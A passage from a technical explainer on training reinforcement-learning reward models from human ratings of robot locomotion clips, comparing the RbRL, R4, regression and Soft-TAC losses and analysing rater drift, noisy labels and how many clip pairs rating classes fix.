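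A rater's standard can also shift without fatigue. Suppose a Cheetah agent has barely learned to move, and a participant rates a clip at 1 metre per second "good" because it is the best so far. Twenty minutes later the agent usually runs at 5 metres per second, and the participant rates a clip at 3 metres per second "bad". Each rating was sensible at the time, but together they rank the slower clip above the faster one, which has the higher return.

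This was a greater risk for White and colleagues, whose participants rated clips while the agent was improving. Kharyal and colleagues used a fixed, random sample of clips and let people practise first, so participants had some idea of the range before they began. Participants could also add classes, which let them record a new extreme without redefining the old classes. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the rater sees both clips together.

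If a rater's standard drifts, early and late ratings of clips with similar returns would differ. The public Hopper ratings could be used to test this if the files preserve the order in which participants rated the clips. Pooling labels from several people can have a similar effect because their standards differ. Christiano and colleagues suggest that inconsistency between contractors labeling the same run may be one reason human feedback did somewhat worse than simulated feedback on most of their Atari games.

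### Raters with a different goal

Raters can be careful and consistent and still contradict the environment return. In the Hopper study by Kharyal and colleagues, the instructions alone could cause this. They described an immediate fall as the worst behaviour, followed by a brief attempt to stand before falling, then a single hop, and finally several hops in a row without a fall. The built-in reward counts only healthy steps and forward speed, apart from a negligible control cost. Some invented clips show how the two criteria differ:

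| Clip | Environment return | Place in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Falls after 10 steps without moving forward | 10 | Lowest |
| Stands still for 200 steps | 200 | Not mentioned |
| Makes one fast hop at 2.5 metres per second and falls after 100 steps | 350 | Second highest |
| Hops repeatedly at 0.5 metres per second for 200 steps | 300 | Highest |
| Hops repeatedly at 3 metres per second for 200 steps | 800 | Highest |

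Under the instructions, slow, steady hopping rates higher than the single fast hop, even though it earns a lower environment return. The last two clips fall in the same category, although one earns 500 points more than the other. A participant who followed the instructions perfectly would therefore give different ratings to clips with similar returns (350 and 300), which is what Kharyal and colleagues observed.

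Participants probably had a lot of room for their own judgement when rating the real clips. The clips' average return was 501, which would take about 120 steps to earn at the pace of the best clip, so a typical clip probably showed sustained hopping. Many clips would then belong in the top category, and the instructions did not say how to rank clips within it. Some participants may have favoured speed and others height or a steady rhythm.

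Christiano and colleagues gave different instructions for the same robot. Their raters had to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right and use its height only to break ties. Data from the two studies could therefore agree to different degrees with the Hopper return, even if the raters were equally careful.

Human raters may also be unable to see part of a built-in reward. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from their tasks because people watching a video cannot see torque. Under the standard HalfCheetah reward, two 50-step clips that look equally fast can differ by up to 30 points because of this penalty.

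People can also deliberately teach the same robot different things. Adikari and colleagues had two of the paper's authors each compare 200 pairs of 50-step clips of a cheetah robot without seeing the built-in rewards. One was told to prefer fast running, and the other to prefer calm movement with little effort. The agent trained on the first rater's choices took long, bounding strides, while the agent trained on the second rater's choices crouched low and covered less ground. The second rater's choices would agree poorly with a return based mainly on speed, even though that rater followed the instruction correctly. The study shows that a difference in raters' goals can carry through to the agent. It used only two raters, who knew the method and had different instructions, so it doesn't show how often raters differ when they receive the same instruction.

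Some qualities that people care about have no built-in measure. *AlignDiff* (2023) describes a method for training walking robots to match chosen attributes. A program could compare clips on speed or height using simulator values, but comparing them on "humanness", or how human the gait looked, required human feedback.

Ant, the four-legged robot, is the clearest case in which a different goal helped. Christiano and colleagues told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright and, if neither was, the one whose centre was higher. Speed to the right only broke ties when both robots were upright or neither was. Under this rule, an upright ant that stands still ranks above a fast one that has tipped over. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but added it to the other terms, so enough speed could outweigh poor posture.

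Human comparisons nevertheless led to a higher environment return than simulated ones, and Christiano and colleagues think the posture rule guided learning better than the handwritten bonus did. An ant that has learned to stay on its feet can then learn to run. The evidence is limited, since the human result comes from a single run and the simulated results are averages of five. In addition, the researchers supplied the posture rule, so the result does not show that people would have chosen a better goal on their own.

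### Human comparisons from larger groups

Most of the human-labelled locomotion data published since 2024 consists of comparisons. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 crowd workers for *Uni-RLHF*, none with a background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers labelled clips from existing datasets for tasks that included HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. To reduce noise, the researchers gave the workers examples and discarded labels from those who agreed too little with experts on a set of check questions.

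They then trained agents on the crowd's labels, on simulated labels and on the built-in reward. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. With the learning algorithm IQL and a simple neural network as the reward model, the averages over nine locomotion datasets were 73.3 for the crowd, 73.7 for simulated labels and 81.6 for the built-in reward.

The first two averages are nearly equal, but on Hopper the two kinds of labels led to very different scores. On one Hopper dataset, the crowd's labels led to a score of 87 and the simulated labels to 70. When the researchers replaced the simple network with a transformer, the crowd's labels led to 23 and the simulated labels to 64. Each score is an average of only three runs. Because the differences are so large and go in opposite directions, it is hard to infer anything about the labels from the agents' scores. The results for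 HalfCheetah were more consistent. With IQL, the crowd's labels led to scores 0.7 to 5 points lower than the simulated labels did, on all three datasets and with both kinds of network. Occasional mistakes by the crowd about speed would produce this pattern, though other explanations are possible.

Yuan and colleagues also report 98% agreement between crowd workers and experts, but that figure comes from a driving task and does not involve an environment return. For locomotion, they cite Kim and colleagues (2023), who found that human and simulated labels often disagreed.

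Later researchers have reused the labels that Kim and colleagues collected. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), the raters were domain experts who followed specific criteria, and most of the datasets contain only 100 pairs of 100-step clips. The labels therefore reflect the criteria as well as the raters' own judgement, as in the Hopper study.

Results from such data support more than one explanation of the disagreement. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports that a method designed to filter out wrong labels improved results on crowd-labelled locomotion data of mixed quality, which suggests that labelling mistakes explain some of the disagreement. On one Walker2d dataset, however, two reward models trained on human labels each produced agents that scored higher on the built-in reward than an agent trained on that reward directly. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward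 Modeling* (2023) found that one existing method did much worse with simulated preferences than with human ones, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable. Results with simulated labels are therefore not always an upper limit on results with human labels.

### The environment return as a yardstick

The results for Ant and Walker2d strengthen an objection to the whole test. A designer chose the environment return, so when raters disagree with it, the return may be wrong. Christiano and colleagues accepted part of this objection when they removed the torque penalties, on the grounds that rewards containing them represent human preferences badly. The theory behind R4 does not require agreement with the environment either, because its guarantees concern the reward function the rater has in mind, which may be quite different from the benchmark's.

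The environment return is used as the standard because it is fixed and anyone can reproduce it. Two laboratories that score the same clip with the same version of the task get the same number, whereas two panels of raters may disagree. The return also does not depend on the ratings being tested. If researchers used the raters' own satisfaction as the standard, they could not tell a rater with unusual taste from one who was clicking at random.

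Both positions are reasonable, and how much weight each deserves depends on the instructions. Christiano and colleagues state that evaluating an agent by a known reward makes sense if that reward generated the human preferences. White and colleagues' Cheetah and Swimmer tasks nearly meet this condition because participants received the environment's own goal, so a low correlation there would be evidence of mistakes or drift. The Hopper study by Kharyal and colleagues meets the condition only partly, and the backflip task does not meet it.

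For Hopper, a second ranking could help explain why the ratings disagree with the environment return. The public dataset includes the robot's states, so an analyst could count hops and falls and rank the clips by the criteria in the instructions. If the ratings matched that ranking much better than they matched the environment return, most of the disagreement would come from the instructions. If they matched both poorly, mistakes, drift or the participants' own tastes would be more likely explanations. If participants saw the same clips, comparing their ratings would help separate shared tastes from individual errors.

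## How a reward model is trained from ratings

A loss function measures how badly a reward model's learned returns fit the ratings, and training adjusts the network to lower it. RbRL's loss requires each clip's learned return to fall within the range of its rating class, while R4's loss only requires the learned returns to put the clips in the right order.

### RbRL: each rating is a range of returns

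The six clips from the earlier example show how White and colleagues compute their loss. Clips A to F have learned returns of 2, 5, 4, 9, 7 and 8, respectively. The rater called A and B bad, C and D neutral, and E and F good.

The method first rescales the learned returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

x = (learned return − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The method then sorts the rescaled returns and sets the class boundaries so that each range holds as many clips as the rater put in that class. Here the rater put two clips in each class, so the boundaries lie at 0.36 and 0.79, halfway between neighbouring returns. Only the counts have to match at this stage, so a range may contain clips that the rater put in a different class. Setting the boundaries this way lets the method adapt to strict and lenient raters.

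Next, the method turns each return into a probability for every class. If class i lies between boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁,

Qᵢ = exp(−k(x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁)) / (sum of the same term over all classes)

The product (x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only inside the range, so the class whose range contains the clip gets the highest probability. The constant k controls how sharply the probabilities change. Finally, the cross-entropy loss adds up −log Q for the class that the rater chose. With k = 30, the value in White and colleagues' own illustration, the six clips give these results:

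| Clip | Rating | Rescaled return | Range it falls in | Probability of the rater's class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bad | 0.00 | Bad | above 0.99 | 0.00 |
| B | Bad | 0.43 | Neutral | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| C | Neutral | 0.29 | Bad | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| D | Neutral | 1.00 | Good | 0.02 | 4.15 |
| E | Good | 0.71 | Neutral | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| F | Good | 0.86 | Good | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Clip D accounts for over 40% of the total, so training would mostly lower its return.

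### Why clips in the same class end up with similar returns

The loss keeps changing after a clip's predicted return has reached the right range. With three classes of equal range and k = 30, a neutral clip adds 0.54 to the loss at a predicted return of 0.35, 0.24 at 0.40 and 0.07 at 0.50, although all three values lie in the neutral range. Training therefore pulls the predicted returns of neutral clips towards the middle of that range.

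This pull towards the middle applies only to the inner classes, although White and colleagues describe it as applying to every class. The lowest class has no class below it, so its probability keeps rising as the return falls to 0. Likewise, the probability of the highest class keeps rising as the return increases to 1. In their five-class illustration, the formula gives the lowest class a probability of 0.76 at the middle of its range and 0.92 at a return of 0.

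In both cases, training pushes the predicted returns of clips with the same rating towards the same value. Recalculating the boundaries does not prevent this. Suppose one model gives six clips, two per class, the returns 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in the correct order, and another gives them 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The second model's total loss is much lower, 0.03 compared with 0.47, even though only the first model orders the clips within each class.

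The strength of this effect depends on k. Moving the neutral clip from 0.35 to 0.50 lowers the loss by 0.47 at k = 30, but by only 0.003 at k = 1. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tested values of k from 0.1 to 10 with simulated ratings on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah, using two and six classes. With the original formula, k = 1 led to the highest policy return in four of the six combinations of task and number of classes. They did not measure rank agreement, so it is unclear whether a low k also preserved more of the order within classes.

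They also tried a formula based on the distance from the middle of each range:

Qᵢ = exp(−k(x − middle of range i)²) / (sum of the same term over all classes)

When all ranges are equally wide, this formula is equivalent to the original, because the exponents differ by a constant that cancels. When the widths differ, the most probable class may not be the one whose range contains the return. For example, if two classes cover 0 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 1, their middles are 0.3 and 0.8, and their probabilities are equal at 0.55. A return of 0.58 is in the lower range, but the formula gives the upper class a higher probability.

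Neither formula was clearly better. On Quadruped with six classes, the best average return was 615 for the new formula and 478 for the original, each with an error of more than 130 points. In the other five combinations of task and number of classes, the best averages differed by at most 31 points. Changing the network's activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies) had a larger effect in one test, raising the return on Cheetah with two classes from 130 to almost 300. Differences between losses are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers tune each method equally carefully.

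### R4: each rating is a rank

For each calculation of the loss, Kharyal and colleagues draw one clip at random from every rating class. They rank the n clips by learned return, from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest, and compare the ranks with the ratings:

loss = (1/n) × sum of (rank − rating)²

In their example, three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and their learned returns rank 0, 2 and 1. The second clip is in the right place and the other two have swapped, so

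loss = ((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3

A complete reversal of three clips would give 8/3. The sum of squared rank differences is also the quantity in Spearman's correlation, so with exact ranks

Spearman = 1 − 6 × loss / (n² − 1)

Minimising R4's loss maximises the average Spearman correlation between learned returns and ratings, over sets containing one clip from each class. With three classes, for example, a loss of 2/3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. No set contains two clips with the same rating, so ties in the ratings cannot affect the correlation.

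The six example clips allow eight such sets. Only two, A-C-E and A-C-F, are in the right order. The other six each have one pair of neighbours swapped, so the average loss is 0.5. In the experiments, each update used 64 random sets, because a single set gives an unreliable direction for changing the network.

Exact ranks change only when two clips trade places, so a small change in the network usually doesn't change the loss, and the training algorithm gets no signal. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, computed with a method by Blondel and colleagues. Soft ranks are fractions that shift gradually with the learned returns when those returns are close, but they become whole numbers when the returns are far apart. The signal then disappears, even if the two clips are in the wrong order. Kharyal and colleagues penalise large learned rewards, which probably helps keep the returns close enough for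 training to work.

R4 and RbRL also weight clips differently. RbRL's loss counts every clip once, so the largest class has the most influence, and White and colleagues expect uneven classes to harm learning. R4 builds each set by taking one clip from each class, so a clip that is alone in its class appears in every set, while a clip in a class of 30 appears in about one set in 30. Participants in the Hopper study used very uneven classes, so this difference may partly explain R4's advantage there. R4's weighting also means that one careless rating can badly distort the learned reward if the clip is alone in its class.

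### What R4's theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove a result about which reward functions minimise their loss. It rests on three assumptions:

- The rater has a fixed reward function and rates without error, and each class covers a range of returns under that function.
- The set of reward functions that the model can represent includes the rater's.
- The soft ranks equal the exact ranks.

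Under these assumptions, a reward function minimises the loss if and only if every clip in a higher class has a higher learned return than every clip in a lower class.

If a reward function orders the classes correctly, the ranks in every set equal the ratings, so the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every set, the ranks always equal the ratings. Any two clips from different classes appear together in some set, so the function must order them correctly.

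The third assumption can be weakened. The result still holds, for reward functions with a slightly positive loss, if every soft rank is off by less than

√2 / (√n + √2)

This allows an error of 0.45 with three classes and 0.31 with ten.

Kharyal and colleagues call the set of minimisers "complete" because it contains every reward function that fits the ratings, and "minimal" because it contains no others. A loss that narrowed the set further would need an extra assumption about the rater and might exclude the rater's own reward function.

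The simulated ratings do not quite meet the first assumption. R4's formula uses discounted returns, but the simulated ratings appear to be based on undiscounted ones. Their thresholds for the Control Suite go up to 1,000, the maximum undiscounted return for an episode, while a discounted return cannot exceed 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. Discounting can change the order of clips, so the rating classes may overlap in discounted return. The mismatch is small for 50-step clips and larger for full episodes.

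Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem does not determine the order of two clips with the same rating, however well training goes. It also covers only rated clips. A network could order 100 rated clips perfectly and still misorder new ones, so researchers have to check agreement on other trajectories separately, as Kharyal and colleagues did with TAC.

The ratings don't determine the rewards of single steps. A learned return of 10 for a 50-step clip could come from a reward of 0.2 at every step or from a single reward of 10 when a foot lands. An agent would get steady guidance from the first model but very little from the second. Minimising the loss also doesn't fix the spacing between classes. The average learned returns for bad, neutral and good clips can be 0, 1 and 2 at the minimum, but they can also be 0, 1 and 1,000. An agent trained on the second set of returns would have a much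 stronger reason to risk a bad episode for a chance at a good one.

All these reward functions have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on the network's starting weights, its architecture and the penalty on large rewards.

### Whether the counterexample to RbRL holds

Kharyal and colleagues also argue that the rater's own reward function might not minimise RbRL's loss. In their counterexample, every clip's return lies slightly above the middle of its range. With three equal ranges and a shift of 0.05, the returns are 0.217, 0.55 and 0.883. If the boundaries stay fixed, lowering the neutral clip's return to 0.5 would reduce that clip's loss, so the rater's reward function does not minimise the loss.

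As White and colleagues describe it, RbRL rescales the returns to 0, 0.5 and 1 and moves the boundaries to 0.25 and 0.75. Returns exactly at the middles of the three ranges would give the same result, so the shift has no effect. The counterexample applies to RbRL with fixed boundaries, as Kharyal and colleagues present it.

Their conclusion is still correct, because unevenly spaced returns are still uneven after rescaling. Suppose a bad, a neutral and a good clip have returns of 100, 260 and 900 under the rater's reward function. Rescaling changes these to 0, 0.2 and 1, and the new boundaries are 0.1 and 0.6. All three clips are in the right range, but with k = 30 their total loss is 0.31, compared with 0.014 for evenly spaced returns. If the network can produce the evenly spaced returns, training will move it towards those rather than the rater's true returns.

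This distortion affects the spacing between classes and the order of clips within them. It does not put a neutral clip above a good one, so it need not reduce rank agreement between classes. RbRL in effect adds the assumption that clips with the same rating are about equally good. This is reasonable if the rater uses many narrow classes, but not if "good" covers everything from a slow jog to a sprint.

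### Noisy ratings

R4's theorem assumes ratings without errors, so Kharyal and colleagues analyse separately what happens when a clip could receive different ratings on different occasions. For a single clip, averaged over the possible ratings,

expected loss = (rank − average rating)² + variance of the ratings

The model cannot change the variance of a clip's ratings, so the loss is lowest when the clip's rank equals its average rating. The model can then recover the correct order as long as better clips receive higher ratings on average. For example, a rater might call a truly bad clip bad 60% of the time, neutral 30% and good 10%, for an average of 0.5. If the same rater calls a truly neutral clip bad 20% of the time, neutral 60% and good 20%, its average is 1. The averages are in the correct order even though the rater often mislabels both clips.

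The analysis simplifies the problem in three ways. It ignores the random choice of clips, which noise also affects because R4 draws from the classes the rater assigned, including the wrong ones. Ranks within a set are also close to whole numbers, so they cannot all equal fractional averages at once. People usually rate each clip only once, so the errors can cancel only if the network averages over similar clips by treating them alike.

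Kharyal and colleagues tested the effect of noisy ratings on Inverted Double Pendulum, a non-locomotion task in which a cart balances two linked poles. They chose it because R4 and RbRL had performed similarly on it without noise. They randomly selected a percentage of the clips and moved each clip's rating up or down by one class with equal probability. R4 with 80% of its ratings changed performed about as well as RbRL with 10% changed.

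That is a large difference, but this kind of noise is especially favourable to R4. Upward and downward moves balance out, so the average ratings keep their order at any noise level. Even if labels at the ends of the task's four-class scale could move only inwards, the averages at 80% noise would be 0.4, 1, 2 and 2.6. The test therefore supports the analysis where its condition holds. It does not show how well R4 would work with a rater whose standard drifts or who judges by a different goal, since such errors can reverse the order of the averages.

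RbRL's sensitivity probably comes partly from the logarithm in its loss. A clip's loss grows without bound as the probability of its label approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate training. In R4, each clip contributes at most (n − 1)²/n to a set's loss. Extreme returns can also distort RbRL's rescaling. If the model gave clip D a learned return of 90 instead of 9, the other five clips would fall below 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1, while R4's exact ranks would stay the same.

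### Treating ratings as numbers

A third approach converts each rating into a target for the learned return. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, use the target

target = log(1 + α × (sum of the rating over the steps of the clip))

with α = 0.5, and minimise the squared difference between the learned return and this target. For a 50-step clip, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give targets of 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The gap between the two lowest classes is thus about eight times the gap between the two highest. Nothing in the ratings justifies these distances. Like RbRL, the method also pushes all clips with the same rating towards one return.

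RbRL's cross-entropy loss penalises larger rating errors more heavily, because its classes are neighbouring ranges on one scale. With five equal ranges and k = 30, a clip rated 2 has a loss of 1.7 if its predicted return lies in the middle of range 3, and three times that, 5.1, if it lies in the middle of range 4. Wu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, so that confusing a 3 with a 4 counts the same as confusing it with a 1. This is true of an ordinary classifier, but not of RbRL.

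Their full method combines RbRL's loss, L₁, with the regression loss, L₂:

total = L₁/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L₂/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂

The network learns λ₁ and λ₂ along with the reward. For given L₁ and L₂, the total loss is lowest when λ₁² = L₁ and λ₂² = L₂, so the smaller loss gets the larger weight. Wu and colleagues interpret the weights as the model's confidence in each part. However, the two losses have different units, so the part with the smaller loss does not necessarily describe the rater better.

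They tested the method on six Control Suite tasks, including HalfCheetah, Walker and Quadruped, with 2,000 simulated ratings, two to six classes and 10 runs per setting. The combined loss led to higher policy returns than RbRL. With a suitable number of classes, it also led to higher returns than training the same algorithm on the built-in reward. This second comparison favors the combined loss, because the researchers could pick the best of five class counts after seeing the results. They did not report rank agreement, so the improvement could come from reward spacing that makes the policy easier to train rather than from a more accurate order.

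### Soft-TAC: training on rank agreement itself

R4's loss is closely related to Spearman's correlation. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani and colleagues instead built a loss on Kendall's tau. Their method, Soft-TAC, learns from pairs of clips. If d is the learned return of the preferred clip minus that of the other,

loss = 1 − average of tanh(αd)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. As α grows, the contribution of each correctly ordered pair approaches 1 and that of each incorrectly ordered pair approaches −1, so the average approaches Kendall's tau if there are no ties. The experiments used α = 1.

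Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large α and error-free labels, the reward functions that minimise the Soft-TAC loss are exactly those that reproduce every preference. If an experimenter makes the pairs by comparing clips from different rating classes, these are the same reward functions as in R4's theorem. Soft-TAC then leaves the same things undetermined as R4, including the order of clips within each class.

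This loss differs most from the usual cross-entropy loss for preferences, log(1 + exp(−d)), on pairs that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin. The slope in the table is the size of the change in the loss for a small change in d, and it determines how strongly a pair influences training.

| d | Soft-TAC loss | Soft-TAC slope | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
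| 0 (tied) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 (wrong) | 1.96 | 0.07 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −10 (very wrong) | 2.00 | almost 0 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

With Soft-TAC, a pair on which the model strongly disagrees with the label has almost no influence on training. This helps if the label is a mistake, but if the label is right, training may never correct the model's error.

Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, again for very large α, random label errors do not change the best reward function as long as each pair is more likely to be labeled correctly than incorrectly. The result concerns the average loss over an unlimited supply of pairs. Pairs made from ratings provide less independent information than their number suggests, because many pairs share the same rating. One Hopper participant's 114 ratings yielded 4,703 pairs, and a single careless rating could have mislabeled dozens of them.

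A small example in the paper shows why a lower loss need not mean a better ranking. The model learns one weight that multiplies the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one of its five training comparisons is mislabeled. Training with Soft-TAC ends with a weight of about 2.3, while training with cross-entropy makes little progress because the wrong label keeps pulling the weight down. But cross-entropy is lowest for these labels at a weight of about 0.5, and any positive weight ranks the five values correctly, so the two losses differ here in the scale of the reward and not in rank agreement.

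Scale did matter in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers learned the weight for progress along the track and kept the other parts of the reward fixed. Training with Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0, and the resulting agents averaged 271 seconds per lap. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 and an average lap time of 278 seconds.

For Hopper, Muslimani and colleagues converted human ratings collected by Kharyal and colleagues into pairs, leaving out pairs of clips with equal ratings. They trained separate reward models for each of the six participants. Agents earned an average environment return of 1,011 with the Soft-TAC loss and 991 with the cross-entropy loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Agents trained on the built-in reward earned 2,540. A hopper that stands still earns about 1,000, so neither loss produced much more return than standing still.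 On Reacher, Soft-TAC's advantage was larger but still uncertain (p = 0.055).

The R4 agents in the earlier study, trained using ratings from the same participants, earned a return of 1,410 on Hopper. This doesn't establish that R4's loss is better, because the two papers used different numbers of ratings and evaluated their agents differently. A direct comparison would train one reward model with each loss on the same clips and measure tau on clips that neither model had seen.

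### Collecting ratings while the agent learns

All these losses can use a fixed set of ratings, but many experiments collect ratings while the agent is training. The agent produces new clips, the rater labels some of them, and the researchers update the reward model. They then recalculate the rewards in the agent's stored experience so that the agent does not keep learning from outdated rewards.

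The choice of clips determines which parts of the order the model can learn from the ratings. In their simulated experiments, White and colleagues trained several reward models at once and requested ratings for the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. Kharyal and colleagues took a third of their clips from the 30% of recent trajectories with the highest learned returns, and the rest from the remaining 70%. Half the time they cut a clip at random from the trajectory, and otherwise they took the section with the highest learned return. Favoring high learned returns makes it likely that a rater will soon see a strange movement if the model wrongly gives it a high reward.

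They also requested more ratings early in training, when a nearly random reward model could steer the agent toward bad behavior. In two of three tasks, R4 performed about as well without these additions. Requesting more ratings early did not help the competing methods and made some worse.

R4 also allows classes to change during training, as when the simulated rater for Cheetah-run switched from 17 classes to 10. When classes are merged, R4's loss needs new rank numbers but no new boundaries. Merging does remove information, because two poor clips that once had different ratings now have the same one, so the loss no longer depends on which has the higher learned return.

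## How much of the order the rating classes fix

A reward model that fits the ratings perfectly ranks clips from different classes in the order of their classes, but it can rank clips within a class in any order. If the simulated ratings are error-free, the order of each pair of clips from different classes also matches the environment return, so counting these pairs gives a lower limit on rank agreement for the rated clips.

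### Counting the pairs

A set of 100 clips contains 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. If a rater puts 50 clips in each of two classes, 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs span the two classes and 2,450 lie within one. A model that gets every pair across the classes right but every pair within a class wrong has a tau of (2,500 − 2,450)/4,950 = 0.01. If the order within classes is random instead, right and wrong pairs there cancel out on average, and the expected tau is 2,500/4,950 = 0.51, which is also the share of pairs whose order the classes fix.

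| Class sizes | Pairs fixed | Share of all pairs | Lowest possible tau | Expected tau, random order within classes | Lowest possible Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes of 50 | 2,500 | 51% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 classes of 25 | 3,750 | 76% | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 10 classes of 10 | 4,500 | 91% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 85, 5, 5 and 5 | 1,350 | 27% | −0.45 | 0.27 | −0.23 |

These values compare the model with the environment return, so the ceiling that tied ratings set on tau-b does not apply.

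A model can therefore fit two-class ratings perfectly and still show almost no rank agreement by tau. Spearman's correlation falls less than tau when the classes are equal in size, because an error within a class moves a clip only a limited distance from its correct rank. Adding classes also brings diminishing gains. Going from two classes to four fixes the order of another 1,250 pairs, while going from four to ten fixes only 750 more.

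For a large set of clips, the share of pairs fixed is

share = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where pᵢ is the share of clips in class i. With n equal classes this is 1 − 1/n.

### What uneven classes cost

In the last row of the table, a rater calls 85 clips bad and puts five in each of three better classes. These four classes fix the order of little more than half as many pairs as two equal classes would. A model could fit every rating and still put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one.

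Human ratings are less extreme but still uneven. The Hopper participant who gave 114 ratings ordered 4,703 of the 6,441 possible pairs, or 73%. Three or four equal classes would order about the same share, although participants in that study used between 4 and 12.

Simulated ratings can be uneven too, because experimenters often collect them early in training, when a nearly random policy produces mostly poor clips. Where the class boundaries lie then matters a lot. Rose and colleagues varied the boundaries on Cheetah. With two classes and RbRL's original formula, they got the best policy return with a threshold of 12.5 points, which is a speed of 2.5 metres per second for a 50-step clip. Splitting the 50-point range evenly would put the threshold at 5 metres per second, which few early clips would reach.

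Imbalance also disrupts training. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* that RbRL sets its boundaries separately for each small batch of clips, and that a batch may contain only one class. If 95% of the ratings are "bad", a random batch of 16 clips has a 44% chance of containing only "bad" clips. Such a batch has no pairs to order, and the model drifts towards predicting the dominant class for every clip.

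Their remedy is to include every class in each batch and give rare classes more weight in the loss. In simulated robot-arm tasks, with an AI model as the rater, this improved the agents' success rates, most clearly in two of the three tasks. R4's sampling already has a similar balance. Balanced sampling makes better use of the ordered pairs but doesn't add any, so the rater with 85 bad clips still orders only 1,350 pairs. Ordering more pairs requires different clips or different class boundaries. For example, the six equally filled classes that Kharyal and colleagues used for HalfCheetah fix the order of about 83% of the pairs.

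### Why a model can do better than the guarantee

A reward model has to fit all the classes with one reward function, applied to every step of every clip. Suppose nine cheetah clips have steady speeds of 1 to 9 metres per second, and a rater calls the slowest three bad, the next three neutral and the fastest three good. The ratings order 27 of the 36 pairs. If the learned reward is speed multiplied by a weight, the weight must be positive to rank the classes correctly, and any positive weight also orders the other nine pairs correctly.

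Real clips strengthen this effect because they mix good and bad moments. A neutral clip may contain some steps at 3 metres per second, like those in a bad clip, and others at 7, like those in a good one. The model cannot easily use a separate scale for each class when the classes share many states.

A neural network, however, is more flexible than a single weight. A network with one layer of 100 units that takes HalfCheetah's 17 state values and six action values as inputs has about 2,500 parameters. It could learn a reward that is nearly flat within each class and jumps at the boundaries. To reverse the order within every class, it would have to learn a stranger function that falls as speed rises and then jumps up at each boundary, so the worst case in the table is unlikely in practice.

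A more realistic failure occurs when a part of the environment reward matters within classes but hardly affects which class a clip belongs to. HalfCheetah's control cost is an example. Consider three clips:

| Clip | Rating | Speed (metres per second) | Sum of squared actions per step | Built-in reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Good | 5.0 | 1 | 4.9 |
| H | Good | 5.2 | 5 | 4.7 |
| N | Neutral | 3.0 | 1 | 2.9 |

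Suppose the learned reward is speed − w × (sum of squared actions). Any w below 0.55 ranks both good clips (G and H) above the neutral one, including w = 0, which ignores effort. But the model ranks G above H, as the environment does, only if w is above 0.05. A finer rating scale would help if one of its boundaries fell between the clips' returns over 50 steps, which are 245 for G and 235 for H.

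The order within the top class can also be wrong, because no higher class forces the reward to keep rising. In their experiments with ratings collected during training, Kharyal and colleagues passed the network's output through a tanh function, which keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1. If the network already gives almost 1 to every step of a fast run, it can score a sprint only slightly higher. RbRL's loss adds to the problem by pulling clips with the same rating towards the same return.

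White and colleagues suggest learning a reward from ratings first and then refining it with pairwise comparisons. Comparing clips from the same rating class would order the pairs that the ratings leave unordered.

### Experiments on the number of classes

If using more rating classes fixes the order of more pairs, rank agreement should improve. The published experiments on the number of classes cannot confirm this because they measure the trained policy's return rather than rank agreement.

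White and colleagues used simulated ratings with two to six evenly spaced classes. On Walker, more classes led to higher policy returns. On Quadruped, they led to lower ones. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern when they ran RbRL as a baseline, with 10 runs per setting:

| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
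|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 633 ± 49 | 606 ± 44 | 723 ± 41 | 798 ± 29 |
| Quadruped | 454 ± 89 | 308 ± 62 | 228 ± 40 | 200 ± 46 |
| HalfCheetah | 163 ± 42 | 239 ± 35 | 205 ± 16 | 235 ± 46 |

(The values are mean environment returns with standard errors.)

The decline on Quadruped in White and colleagues' experiment must come from how the method uses the ratings or how the agent learns from the reward, not from lost information. Six evenly spaced classes keep every boundary of the two-class and three-class scales and add new ones. For the same clips and an error-free rater, the six-class ratings therefore order every pair that the coarser ratings order, and usually more. White and colleagues suspect their choice of boundaries, while Rose and colleagues blame uneven classes.

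The decline does not always occur on Quadruped either. Rose and colleagues compared two classes with six on this task, using the same number of simulated ratings as White and colleagues. Six classes led to a higher average return at all five values of k they tried (for example, 478 against 149 at k = 1), though many of the margins of error were large.

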